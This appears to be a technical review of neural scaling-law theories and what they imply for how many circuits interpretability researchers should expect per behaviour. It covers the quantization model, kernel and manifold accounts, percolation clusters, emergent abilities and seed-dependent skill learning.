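Kernel regression predicts the answer for a new input by comparing it with all the training examples, using a fixed measure of similarity called a kernel. With a suitable initialisation, training an extremely wide neural network is equivalent to kernel regression. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, calculated how the error of kernel regression falls with more data.

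Any kernel has a set of characteristic functions, called eigenmodes, each with an eigenvalue that measures how readily the kernel can represent it. The function to be learned is a weighted sum of these modes, and the average error is a sum with one term per mode. Bordelon and colleagues showed that an extra training example removes a larger percentage of the error in modes with larger eigenvalues, so those modes are learned faster.

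When inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and d is very large, learning happens in stages. With around d² examples, the learner has learned the linear patterns, part of the quadratic ones and none of the cubic ones. The theory closely matched experiments on artificial data and handwritten digits, including experiments with trained neural networks.

Earlier kernel theory, which Bordelon and colleagues cite, had shown that the error follows a power law when both the eigenvalues and the target's weights on the eigenmodes follow power laws. As with quanta, the modes form a ranked list that is learned roughly from the top, and the remaining loss is the sum of the tail. But each eigenmode is a pattern over all possible inputs, and a single formula computes every prediction from all the modes together. No mode belongs to a particular kind of prompt, so ablating one would disturb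 predictions across all inputs. A system with only one mechanism can therefore have a long ranked list of learnable units.

### One smooth function

In *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (2022), Sharma and Kaplan assumed that real data lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the raw input. They also assumed that a network approximates one continuous function on this surface, rather than learning a list of separate items.

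A larger network can divide the surface into smaller cells. If the surface has D dimensions, N cells have sides of length proportional to N^(−1/D). If the network treats the function as constant within each cell, its error is proportional to that length, so the squared error falls as N^(−2/D). A ReLU network instead fits a sloping plane in each cell, so its error is proportional to the length squared and the squared error falls as N^(−4/D). In general, the squared error falls as N^(−c/D), where c depends on how flexibly the network can fit each cell.

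For a typical function and a ReLU network, the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for language models would imply about 53 dimensions. The cells can be counted but are not skills, because a larger network redraws all of them and makes each prediction slightly more accurate, rather than acquiring rare abilities from a long tail.

### Many clusters or one

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) derives both pictures from one model of data. In this model, every possible input is a point on a grid with many dimensions. Two neighbouring points connect if the same function gives the right answers for both, and chains of connected points form clusters. Writing Python and choosing chess moves require different functions, so inputs from these two tasks would fall into different clusters.

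Brill assumed that the structure of the world has no systematic relation to the format of a network's input data, and so treated the connections as random. This allowed the use of percolation theory, which studies how randomly connected points form clusters. If the share of neighbouring pairs that connect is below a critical value, there are only finite, separate clusters. Above that value, one cluster spans the whole grid and contains most of the connected points. This case corresponds to the manifold of Sharma and Kaplan.

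At the critical share, clusters of all sizes occur. If the grid has six or more dimensions, the number of clusters of size s falls as s^(−5/2). Brill treated each cluster's function as a quantum and derived that the size of the kth largest cluster is proportional to k^−2. In the quantization model, use frequencies fall as k^−(α+1) and α is left free. Brill's result sets α = 1, which predicts exponents of 1 for model size and 0.5 for data.

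This value of α depends on how the clusters are ranked. Brill ranked them using the probability that a random point lies in a cluster of at least a given size, which gives large clusters extra weight. If each cluster were counted once, size would fall as k^(−2/3), too slowly for the sum over infinitely many clusters to be finite. Most of the data would then lie in small clusters, and α would not be positive. Brill's simulations cannot show which ranking is right, because they grew each cluster outwards from a starting point, which gives large clusters the same extra weight.

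Even with many clusters, the loss may not behave as the quantization model predicts. The network has to approximate a function on each cluster, and the error there falls as a power law in the capacity devoted to that cluster, with exponent c/D, as it does on a manifold. An ideal learner devotes capacity to the largest cluster first, then to smaller ones as the gains from the larger ones shrink. If the functions are easy to approximate, the loss depends mainly on how many clusters the network has learned, as with quanta. If they are hard, the network uses most of its capacity on a few large clusters, and the loss falls at the rate for a single smooth function. In high dimensions D is 4 for these clusters, so c/D is 1 for a typical ReLU network. This equals α, so the network is on the border between the two regimes.

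Brill tested the predictions with nearest-neighbour regression on 316 simulated clusters, using 50 random seeds. The scaling curves agreed well with the theory. But the regression method had c/D = 0.5, so the model-size experiment fell in the smooth-function regime and the data experiment on the border. Neither reached the regime in which the loss depends on how many clusters have been learned. Brill also told the learner which cluster each point belonged to, which a language model would have to infer.

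Brill thought that language probably consists of many clusters, given the range of tasks that language models perform. The comparison with measured exponents is inconclusive. The theory predicts an exponent of 0.5 for data, while the corrected Chinchilla fit gives about 0.37. For parameters, the theory predicts 1, far above the measured 0.35. If effective capacity grows in proportion to a network's width instead, the prediction becomes 0.387, but this relation is a conjecture. Brill treats the theoretical exponents as limits that current training may not have reached, so lower measured values do not count against them.

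A sequel, *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (Brill, 2025), considers which features a network trained on such data should have. It would need context features, which identify the cluster an input belongs to, and component features, which describe where the input lies within the cluster. The network should have many features of both kinds when there are many separate clusters, few of either just above the critical share, and many component features but no context features far above it.

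Large clusters contain smaller subclusters, so Brill suggests thinking of the features as a tree. The number of units then depends on how finely one divides the tree. Some experiments with sparse autoencoders show a similar pattern, in which a larger dictionary often splits one broad feature into several narrow ones.

Of all these units, a cluster comes closest to a mechanism because, by definition, one function works throughout it. But this is the function the network should compute, and the network may still share machinery between clusters. The theory also doesn't cover mathematical operations such as modular addition, whose structure comes from logic rather than contingent facts about the world, so it makes no prediction about how many mechanisms they involve.

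### When skills depend on each other

All these lists leave out prerequisites. In the quantization model, a network could in principle learn any quantum first. It learns the common ones first only because they are more useful. The sequential learning in *Physics of Skill Learning* reflects a weak form of dependence, in which skills compete for a network's limited resources even if they have nothing else in common.

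Skills can also be built from other skills. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark studied this in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) with compositional multitask sparse parity, a version of the parity dataset in which several control bits can be on together. The network must give the parity of all the positions that belong to the selected subtasks. If two subtasks have three positions each and do not overlap, the composite is the parity of six bits, which equals the parity of the two subtasks' answers.

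This second route is much easier, because 100 bits contain about 160,000 possible sets of three positions but about 1.2 billion sets of six. Networks learned the composites much faster when trained on a broad mixture that included the simple subtasks, and sometimes learned them only then. So how soon a network learns a composite depends on what else is in the data as well as on the composite's own frequency. A network that learns this way would presumably also reuse the simple mechanisms, so it would have fewer distinct mechanisms than tasks.

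Language has a nested structure, with words forming phrases and phrases forming sentences. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) models this with an artificial grammar whose rules have power-law frequencies. Those frequencies set the exponent of the learning curve when the task is to classify whole sequences, but when the task is to predict the next token, they affect only the curve's local details, not its exponent. If the same is true of natural language, one could infer little from a loss curve's exponent about how often a model needs each skill.

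Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for prerequisites in real language models. Their implicit curriculum hypothesis is that models acquire skills in a stable order, with simple skills before those composed from them. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word, forming a plural or naming a country's capital, and 38 composites that chain simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using versions saved at intervals over the first trillion tokens of training.

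A task counted as learned once accuracy passed a fixed threshold. With the threshold at 80 per cent, the rank correlation between two models' learning orders averaged 0.81 over all 45 pairs and never fell below 0.64. The models learned copying early, and multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning late. The order was similar even for models trained on different mixtures of data, which supports the quantization model's assumption that networks learn in a common order. However, the correlations dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the fixed threshold with progress relative to each model's own best accuracy. They attributed the drop to weak models, which can come close to their own low best accuracy without being able to do the task.

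Evidence that composites depend on their components is less clear. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite appeared no earlier than its components. In 19 it appeared before one of them, and in three it appeared before both. The scoring explains some of the expected order, since a model must get both steps right to produce "RUNNING". The 22 exceptions suggest either that models sometimes solve a composite without chaining the steps, or that a prompt for the simple task can fail to elicit a skill the model already has.

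Liu and colleagues also extracted a vector for each task from the model's activations as it begins its answer. Tasks with similar vectors had similar learning curves, so the researchers could predict the curve of a composite task they had left out, with R² averaging between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model. When they predicted from simple tasks alone, the average error in predicted accuracy rose from about 11 to 24 percentage points, which suggests that composites share something their components lack.

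These results do not show that prerequisites cause the order. All the models learned largely from human writing, in which simple operations are probably more common as well as easier, so learning the most common operations first could produce much of the same order. The tasks are also not a list of the models' own skills, since Liu and colleagues chose them for their known structure and do not claim that they match units inside the network.

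The theories often predict similar loss curves but have very different implications for the number of mechanisms.

| Theory | Unit | Source of the power law | Implied number of mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization model | Skill or fact in the network | Assumed use frequencies | One per quantum |
| Hutter | Labelled item | Assumed item frequencies | One lookup procedure is enough |
| Feldman | Subpopulation of inputs | None derived for the loss | Open; one comparison rule can be enough |
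| Arora and Goyal | Skill that texts require | Scaling law taken as given | Open; several skills per text |
| Bordelon and colleagues | Eigenmode of a kernel | Power-law eigenvalues and target weights | One, with all modes used in every prediction |
| Sharma and Kaplan | None | Dimension of the data manifold | No list to count |
| Brill, many clusters | Cluster of inputs sharing a function | Cluster sizes near the critical share | Up to one per cluster, fewer if clusters share machinery |
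| Compositional parity | Subtask or combination of subtasks | None derived | Fewer than the number of tasks if composites reuse parts |
| Liu and colleagues | Task designed by researchers | None derived | Open |

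## Does a long tail of skills imply many circuits?

The quantization model describes a list of quanta, how often the training data call for each one, and the loss that remains when a network has learned only some of them. It contains no behaviours or circuits. To conclude that a broad behaviour depends on many circuits, one needs four premises:

1. *Decomposition:* a language model's performance is the combined effect of separate quanta.
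2. *Variety:* the prompts of a broad behaviour draw on many different quanta.
3. *Internal tail:* within the behaviour, quanta that are individually rare together serve a large share of the prompts.
4. *Separate mechanisms:* each quantum has a mechanism of its own, so a circuit for one does not cover another.

If all four are true, a circuit found on a narrow set of prompts will capture a few common quanta and miss the rest, and a faithful account of the behaviour will need many mechanisms.

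The quantization model assumes decomposition and comes close to assuming separate mechanisms, since Michaud and colleagues define a quantum as an indivisible computational module. But it assumes nothing about variety, and its power law describes the training data as a whole rather than any one behaviour.

Experiments on individual tokens are needed to test whether networks learn in discrete steps. If they do not, a behaviour could still have many circuits, each improving gradually during training. But there would be no fixed list of mechanisms to count, and we could not use the power law to estimate how many to expect.

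### Breadth of inputs and number of rules

The prompts for a behaviour can vary enormously in content and still require only one rule. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion ordered pairs of tokens A and B, and a text can repeat any of them. A network that learned to repeat each pair separately would need a huge number of quanta, most of them rare. The induction heads that Olsson and colleagues described handle all the pairs with one procedure.

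In the quantization model, induction is plausibly a single, very common quantum. When Michaud and colleagues searched a small Pythia model for quanta, they left out tokens that induction could predict, partly because there were so many. One circuit could therefore explain much of a behaviour that appears in text on every subject.

The separate token-level and word-level heads that Feucht and colleagues identified slightly complicate this example. Llama-2-7b could still copy ordinary English words after the researchers ablated either group, but these are only two general mechanisms, far fewer than a long tail would contain.

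Naming numbers is another task with many inputs and few rules. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, studied how networks turn digits into English words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". They wrote a program to name numbers below a million, divided it into 20 reusable routines, and built a network with the same structure. After training, this network named 97.8 per cent of the test numbers correctly, so 20 quanta are nearly enough for almost a million inputs.

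The researchers also trained an ordinary transformer on 300 numbers and recovered 13 candidate quanta from the way its predictions improved during training. The count depends on the cutoff, since they kept a candidate only if it explained at least 3 per cent of the data they were fitting in its layer. A finer analysis used 22. On held-out data the 13 candidates explained about half of the variation, so the true list may be longer, though it is probably still tiny compared with the number of inputs.

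Even when a short set of rules would solve a task, a network trained on that task may not learn them. An ordinary transformer with roughly as many parameters as the program-based network named only 84.2 per cent of the test numbers correctly. Another, with ten layers, reached 84.9 per cent overall but only 61.7 per cent on numbers with zeros in the middle, such as 3002. With just 300 training examples, these networks had evidently not learned to handle zeros in general.

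Language models seem to have the same trouble with addition, although column-by-column addition with carrying works for numbers of any length. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) examines how Gemma-2-2b adds numbers of up to nine digits. The researchers chose arithmetic because they expected a model that performs well to have learned general rules, and they concluded that this one had not. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) attributes arithmetic in language models to a "bag of heuristics", implemented by neurons that promote answers with simple numerical patterns. One such neuron raises the scores of "5", "05" and "005".

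Both induction and addition have a short general rule. Models appear to have learned the rule for induction, but for addition they rely on many partial rules. So neither the breadth of a behaviour's prompts nor the simplicity of the ideal solution determines how many quanta a model uses for it.

### Does a behaviour inherit the tail?

Even a behaviour that uses many quanta need not have a long tail of its own. The power law applies to the full list of quanta for all the training data and does not constrain how that list divides among the behaviours that people name.

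If a behaviour uses every hundredth quantum (ranks 100, 200, 300 and so on) in a list with α = 0.4, the frequency of its jth quantum is proportional to (100j)^−1.4, and therefore to j^−1.4, which is the same tail as in the full list. A behaviour whose quanta are a random sample of the list would have roughly the same tail.

If the behaviour uses ranks 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, each quantum is only about 4 per cent as frequent as the one before. The most common accounts for 96 per cent of uses, so one circuit would be enough for most purposes. If the behaviour instead uses ranks 1,001 to 1,100, all hundred quanta are about equally common, and it takes about 90 of them to cover 90 per cent of uses, so the behaviour has many mechanisms but no long tail. Each behaviour could also use a single quantum, which would give a long list of rare behaviours with one circuit each. All these divisions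 are compatible with the same power law, and hence the same loss curve.

Minniti and colleagues offer a reason why some behaviours might inherit the tail. They suggest that skills form a hierarchy, with broadly useful routines near the root, such as identifying a noun phrase, and specialised ones further out, such as fixing an off-by-one error in a loop. Suppose that each level has r times as many quanta as the level above, and that each of these is used 1/b times as often. The use frequencies then follow a power law with

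α + 1 = log b / log r

If the number of quanta doubles at each level and the frequency of each falls by a factor of 2.3, α is 0.2. Every branch of such a regular hierarchy has the same shape as the whole, so a behaviour that corresponds to a branch would have the same exponent. A behaviour that corresponds to one routine near the root, as induction might, would have a single quantum. The researchers tested the resulting scaling laws on artificial parity tasks with the hierarchy built in, so we cannot tell from them whether language has this structure.

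The choice of prompts also affects the frequencies. If a researcher draws two numbers at random from all those below a billion, both will have nine digits 81 per cent of the time. Ordinary text presumably contains far more sums like 15 + 85, so the mechanism that a model uses most in practice could be almost absent from the test. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* avoids this problem by analysing each combination of digit lengths separately. Any claim about a behaviour's internal tail therefore has to specify the distribution of prompts.

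### How many quanta would a tail require?

Suppose that a behaviour does have an internal tail of the same form as the full list, and that each prompt uses one quantum. The figures that follow are this report's own calculations. As in the derivation of the loss curve, the share of uses beyond rank n is about

n^−α / (α · ζ(α+1))

If an explanation may leave out a share s of uses, the number of quanta it must cover is

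n ≈ [s · α · ζ(α+1)]^(−1/α)

For 90 per cent coverage, s is 0.1. With α = 0.4, ζ(1.4) is about 3.11, so n is about 0.124^−2.5, or 184. The table gives results for three exponents: 1, which Brill derived; 0.4, from the main parity experiment; and 0.083, implied by the Pythia models.

| α | Quanta for 50% of uses | Quanta for 80% | Quanta for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 32 | 184 |
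| 0.083 | 2,400 | 150 million | 630 billion |

The 80 per cent column matters because many circuit searches stop at that level of performance. When the tail is heavy, stopping there leaves out most of the quanta needed for higher performance. Going from 80 to 90 per cent doubles the number of quanta when α is 1, but multiplies it by about 4,200 when α is 0.083.

No existing Pythia model could contain 630 billion quanta, since the largest that Michaud and colleagues tested has 6.4 billion parameters outside its embeddings. But a circuit has to explain only what the model can do, so the list should end at the last quantum the model has learned. If α is 0.083 and the model has learned a million quanta, about 83,000 of them cover 90 per cent of the uses of that shorter list. Cutting off the tail therefore reduces the number of quanta needed for 90 per cent coverage by a factor of more than seven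 million.

Small changes to the exponent matter almost as much. Replacing 0.083 with 0.076, which Kaplan and colleagues measured, raises the figure for an unlimited list from 630 billion to about 8 trillion. The two values that Xu and colleagues obtained, 0.135 and 0.496, imply about 14.5 million and about 60 quanta. So we cannot tell from loss curves whether a 90 per cent explanation involves dozens of mechanisms or millions, even if every premise of the argument is true.

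A related question is how many quanta a researcher would encounter in a set of m prompts. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species a sample will contain. Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman (2007), in *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes*, survey the mathematics. The probability that none of the m prompts uses quantum k is (1 − p_k)^m, so the expected number of distinct quanta is

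D(m) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_k)^m]

where the sum runs over all ranks k. For a power law and large m, this becomes

D(m) ≈ Γ(1 − β) · (m / ζ(α+1))^β, with β = 1/(α+1)

For any given α, the gamma function Γ(1 − β) is a constant, so the number of distinct quanta grows as m^(1/(α+1)). With α = 0.4, β is about 0.71 and Γ(1 − β) is about 3.15, so the formula gives 38 distinct quanta in 100 prompts and 195 in 1,000. The exact sums are 37 and 194.

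| α | Distinct quanta in 100 prompts | Distinct quanta in 1,000 prompts | Chance that the next prompt after 1,000 needs a new quantum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 43 | 2% |
| 0.4 | 37 | 194 | 14% |
| 0.083 | 84 | 710 | 66% |

With α = 0.4, only 11 quanta have a frequency above one in 100, so most of the 37 are rarer than that. About 27 of the 37 would occur in just one of the 100 prompts. A circuit search that averages edge scores over all the prompts would give these quanta very little weight, so the resulting circuit would mainly reflect the most common quanta, including the first, which would occur in about 32 of the prompts.

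If each prompt used five independent quanta, 100 prompts would be equivalent to 500 that use one each, and the expected number of distinct quanta would rise from 37 to about 118.

If a behaviour instead had a short list of 20 equally common quanta, the first 100 prompts would usually include all 20, and another 900 would add almost nothing. The rate at which new quanta appear is therefore more informative than the number found in any one set of prompts.

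### Does each quantum have its own mechanism?

Two quanta can be separate items on the list and still use some of the same parts of the network. A model may know the capital of France but not the capital of Laos, so the two facts behave like separate quanta. But it could retrieve every capital with the same attention heads and store only the facts in different places. A circuit made up of whole heads and MLP blocks might then cover all capitals, common and rare, in which case the long tail of stored facts would not produce a long tail of circuits. Minniti and colleagues explicitly allow several quanta to share parameters in their framework, as long as one can track their separate contributions.

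Training data may affect whether related skills share a mechanism. In one experiment, Minniti and colleagues used pairs of tasks in which a child task combined the answer to a parent task with the parity of two further bits. They kept the functions the same but varied how often each kind of question appeared. When child questions were 1.1 times as common as parent questions, the networks learned the parent first in all 96 cases. When child questions were five times as common, the networks learned the child first in 73 of the 96, apparently without relying on the parent. The order of learning is only indirect evidence, because the researchers did not establish whether the networks reused the parent's computation internally.

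Measurements on language models depend heavily on the size of the units researchers count. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared the circuits for six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and science questions, in five models. It first treated each attention head and MLP block as one unit. With one standard scoring method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. Most of the units in the circuits were the same MLP blocks, whatever the task.

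The result reversed when Li and Subramani used individual neurons as units. Ablating a task's own neurons then did far more damage than ablating another task's. But the neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's prompts typically made up only about 4 per cent of any one prompt's circuit. Different prompts may rely on different mechanisms, or one mechanism may involve a large pool of neurons from which the scoring method picks different ones each time.

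Even a shared component can do different things on different prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that the signals in the indirect-object circuits group by sentence template, and by language within each template. Researchers would count one mechanism if they define it by its components, but might count several if they define it by its signals.

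For the same reasons, counting circuits is a poor way to count quanta. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that paraphrasing a prompt can yield a very different circuit, even when people would regard the task as the same. Circuits also vary with the scoring method. In Li and Subramani's experiments, the circuits that two methods found for the same task overlapped less than the circuits that one method found for two different tasks.

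### What larger models add

How much there is to explain also depends on what changes when a model grows. In his January 2026 essay, Michaud described three possibilities.

One possibility, from the original quantization model, is that a larger network keeps the mechanisms of a smaller one and adds rarer ones. Explanations would then accumulate, and each new mechanism would matter for fewer prompts than the last. The extra work needed to explain the larger network depends on α. If the number of learned quanta grows from a thousand to a million, the number needed to cover 90 per cent of uses rises from about 370 to 83,000 when α is 0.083, but only from about 71 to 171 when α is 0.4.

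Another possibility is that all the circuits reorganise as models grow. Circuits found in small models would then be unreliable guides to large ones, and researchers might have to start again at each size. There could be less to explain or more, since a larger model might replace a collection of heuristics for addition with one general procedure, or split a general mechanism into specialised ones.

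Components can change roles during training. Some of the word-level copying heads that Feucht and colleagues found in OLMo-2-7b had scored highly for token-level copying earlier in training, although the pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9b. But changes within one training run do not show that models of different sizes are organised differently.

In Michaud's remaining picture, larger models acquire mechanisms that are useful on many tokens but hard to learn. The version of the quantization model in *Olmo Hybrid* makes room for this. There, a task becomes learnable when the number of training tokens D satisfies

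D ≥ T_k / p_k

where T_k is the number of relevant tokens needed to learn task k. Suppose that one task is relevant to a tenth of all tokens but takes 10 million relevant tokens to learn. Another is relevant to one token in a million and takes 100. Both become learnable at 100 million tokens, even though the first is 100,000 times as common.

Minniti and colleagues derived a similar rule, in which the time to learn a quantum is proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency. Difficulty in their theory depends on what the network has already learned. For example, a network may have difficulty learning x^8 directly but learn it easily after learning to square a number, because squaring x three times gives x^8.

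If mechanisms of this kind cause most of the improvement in larger models, a small number of new circuits could account for changes on a large share of prompts. Those circuits might be complicated, since the mechanisms were hard to learn. It would also be hard to infer from the loss curve how common each mechanism is. At any amount of data, the reducible loss would depend on the share of uses whose mechanisms the model has not yet learned, because they are either rare or difficult. That share can follow a power law even if the use frequencies do not.

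If a few common mechanisms produced most of the gains, and each appeared suddenly, the mean loss would fall in visible steps. It generally falls smoothly, so there must be many such mechanisms, or they must develop gradually. In a hierarchy of 60 parity tasks, Minniti and colleagues found that a task's frequency alone explained about 91 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of learning time. Each further level of the hierarchy added only about 14 per cent to the learning time. But all the tasks consisted of similarly simple steps, so they probably differed less in difficulty than language skills do.

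Real models may well combine all three pictures. For someone studying a single behaviour, the pictures differ in whether an explanation from a smaller model still holds in a larger one, and in how many prompts each newly found mechanism affects.

### The conditional prediction

A long tail of skills in the training data does not by itself imply many circuits for each behaviour. It supports a narrower prediction about behaviours made up of many items that a model cannot derive from one another, such as unrelated facts, irregular forms or separate heuristics. If these items have long-tailed frequencies in the prompts and do not share most of their mechanisms, a circuit found on common prompts should be less faithful on rare ones. The number of mechanisms found should also keep growing with the number of prompts m, roughly as m^(1/(α+1)). This α is specific to the behaviour and may differ from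 the one implied by the model's loss curve.

When a model handles a behaviour with a general rule, the same reasoning predicts few mechanisms, however varied the prompts are. The single circuit for induction fits this prediction, but it refutes the stronger claim that all broad behaviours have many mechanisms.

If the number of mechanisms levelled off early in a behaviour made up of many unrelated items, that would count against the prediction. With α = 0.4, for example, the number should rise from 37 to 194 between 100 and 1,000 prompts, so finding the same 20 mechanisms in both sets would rule out a tail of that kind. If researchers derived a circuit only from common items and it remained faithful on rare ones, that would also rule out such a tail. If ablating the mechanism for one item damaged all the others equally, the items would probably share that mechanism.

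For a fair test, researchers would also have to choose the behaviours before anyone had looked at their circuits, since examples on either side are easy to find. Rai and colleagues have already found that variants of a single task can rely on different mechanisms. Comparing a few hand-picked variants can show that a behaviour has several mechanisms, but to measure a tail, researchers would need prompts in the proportions in which they naturally occur.

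## Are skills learned all at once, and one per token?

Most estimates of how many quanta a behaviour needs assume that each prompt uses one quantum and that a model either has that quantum or lacks it. Researchers can roughly check both assumptions by following the loss on individual tokens as models grow or as training proceeds. They can also train the same model many times and see whether a skill always appears at the same point.

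### Monogenic and polygenic tokens

A token is monogenic if its prediction depends on a single quantum, and polygenic if several quanta affect it. In the sum 457 + 268 = 725, a model only has to add 7 and 8 and keep the last digit to produce the final 5. To produce the 2, it has to add 5, 6 and the 1 carried from the units column. If adding digits and carrying are separate quanta, the 5 is monogenic and the 2 is polygenic.

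Polygenic tokens make it harder to count skills by counting circuits. If a model has only ten mechanisms and each prompt uses three of them, a researcher who traced a circuit for every prompt could find up to 120 different circuits, one for each combination of three mechanisms.

They also weaken the prediction that a circuit found on common prompts should fail on rare ones. The model may handle a rare prompt mainly with common quanta, while a rare quantum adds a small improvement. A circuit containing only the common quanta would then be fairly faithful on nearly every prompt, however long the tail is.

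### The loss on individual tokens

Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens of test text. The models had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings.

In the simplest version of the quantization model, every token has a loss of b before the language model learns its quantum and a afterwards. A histogram of the losses should therefore have two peaks, with more tokens in the low-loss peak for larger models. The Pythia losses did not have two peaks. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and their share grew with model size. This is only weak evidence against discrete skills, because tokens differ in how predictable they are. Even a perfect model can't know which name follows "My name is". If a and b vary from token to token, the two peaks will blur into each other.

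Tokens with losses near zero contributed little to the mean loss, most of which came from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits. The model had given these tokens probabilities between about one in 32 and one in a thousand. Scaling laws therefore depend mostly on tokens that models predict badly, whereas circuit researchers usually choose prompts that a model gets right.

Following one token across model sizes avoids comparing unlike tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped sharply between one size and the next, but on most it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues therefore suspected that, if the quantization hypothesis holds, most tokens are polygenic.

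These curves are coarse because they cover only seven models, each on average about 2.6 times as large as the one before. A loss that fell steadily while the model doubled in size could therefore look like a jump. The researchers also noted that some sharp drops might be noise, which they could have checked with several training runs at each size.

The same reasoning applies to whole tasks. A benchmark score should climb slowly if the task needs quanta that models learn at widely different sizes. It should jump if the task needs only one quantum, or several that models learn at about the same size. So even a real jump in the score doesn't show that the task has a single mechanism.

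### Jumps that come from the metric

Sudden jumps in benchmark performance were already well known. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Such abilities look like evidence for discrete skills.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo offered a different explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose that a model's probability p of getting a single token right rises smoothly with size. If an answer has m tokens and a researcher counts it as correct only when all of them are, the expected accuracy is about p^m, treating errors as independent. The expected number of wrong tokens is about m · (1 − p). For a five-token answer, the two measures behave very differently:

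| Probability of getting each token right | Expected accuracy on the whole answer | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

Accuracy stays low and then climbs steeply, even though the model improves gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance on the longer answers jumped with model size when they scored answers by whether every digit was right, but improved smoothly when they scored the same answers by how many tokens would need changing. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model did better than chance, which the original tests had been too small to detect.

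They then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities others had reported there appeared under one of two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. That figure doesn't prove much alone, because it only shows which metrics were in use when people reported jumps. Changing the metric while keeping the model's outputs fixed is a better test. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jumps disappeared when the researchers replaced a right-or-wrong score on multiple-choice questions with one based on the probability the model gave to the right option.

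Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think this work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. It is also only a limited objection to the quantization model. Michaud and colleagues measured loss, which has no pass mark, so a pass mark cannot explain the sharp drops they found on single tokens. The smooth curves of Schaeffer and colleagues also average over many test problems, and an average can hide separate jumps, as it does in multitask sparse parity. Their results mean that sudden benchmark gains are not evidence for discrete skills, but they do not show that a model learns each skill gradually.

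### Training the same model many times

In his January 2026 essay, Michaud returned to the possibility that the sharp drops were noise. He described a comparison of several training runs of Pythia's 160-million-parameter model with different random seeds. Many of the drops depended on the seed. Some of these may have been noise, as he and his colleagues had suspected, but a seed-dependent drop could also reflect a real skill that the model learns only in some runs, or at different times in different runs.

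Telling these apart requires many runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition with numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size. The smallest models all failed. Above a certain size, the runs split into two groups, one that mostly failed and one that did well. As models grew further, the share of successful runs rose gradually. Someone who trained only one model per size would have seen a sudden jump at a size that depended on the random seed.

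The researchers repeated the analysis using the highest loss on any token of an answer, averaged over the test problems. This measure has no pass/fail threshold, yet the runs still formed two groups, so the original metric had not created the split.

To run a more realistic test without the cost of training hundreds of large language models from scratch, Zhao and colleagues used pretrained Qwen2.5 models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10 per cent of the data, the models with 0.5 billion parameters split into a group with accuracy near zero, which had failed to learn the answer format, and a group at or above 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. The models with 1.5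 billion parameters all scored around or above that level. Across runs of the smaller model, the distribution of MMLU loss also had more than one peak, while the distribution of ordinary training loss had a single smooth peak.

These experiments are the best evidence so far that a network can either have or lack a skill even when its overall loss does not indicate which. They also show why averaging over seeds, a test Michaud and colleagues had suggested, cannot settle whether learning is discrete. Suppose a token's loss is 8 bits without a skill and 1 bit with it. If the share of runs with the skill rises from one in ten at the smallest network size to three, six and nine in ten at larger sizes, the mean loss falls from 7.3 bits to 5.9, 3.8 and 1.7. This decline is smooth even though each run's loss is either 8 bits or 1 bit. The spread of losses across runs is therefore more informative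 than the mean.

Runs can also differ in which rule they learn. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The training examples fitted both the correct rule, which depends on sentence structure, and a simpler one based on word order. On test sentences where the two rules give different answers, most six-layer models always followed sentence structure, and some always followed word order. Most three-layer models scored around 70 per cent, applying neither rule consistently. If language models vary in this way, two runs of the same model could use different mechanisms for the same behaviour, whereas the quantization model assumes that well-trained networks learn skills in order from a common list.

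Many of these tests require models to generalise beyond their training data, and several solutions may fit that data equally well. Chance may matter less when models predict ordinary text. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied text prediction more directly in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, using ten training runs for each of five Pythia sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They chose individual prompts that required repeating a sequence, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list or identifying an indirect object.

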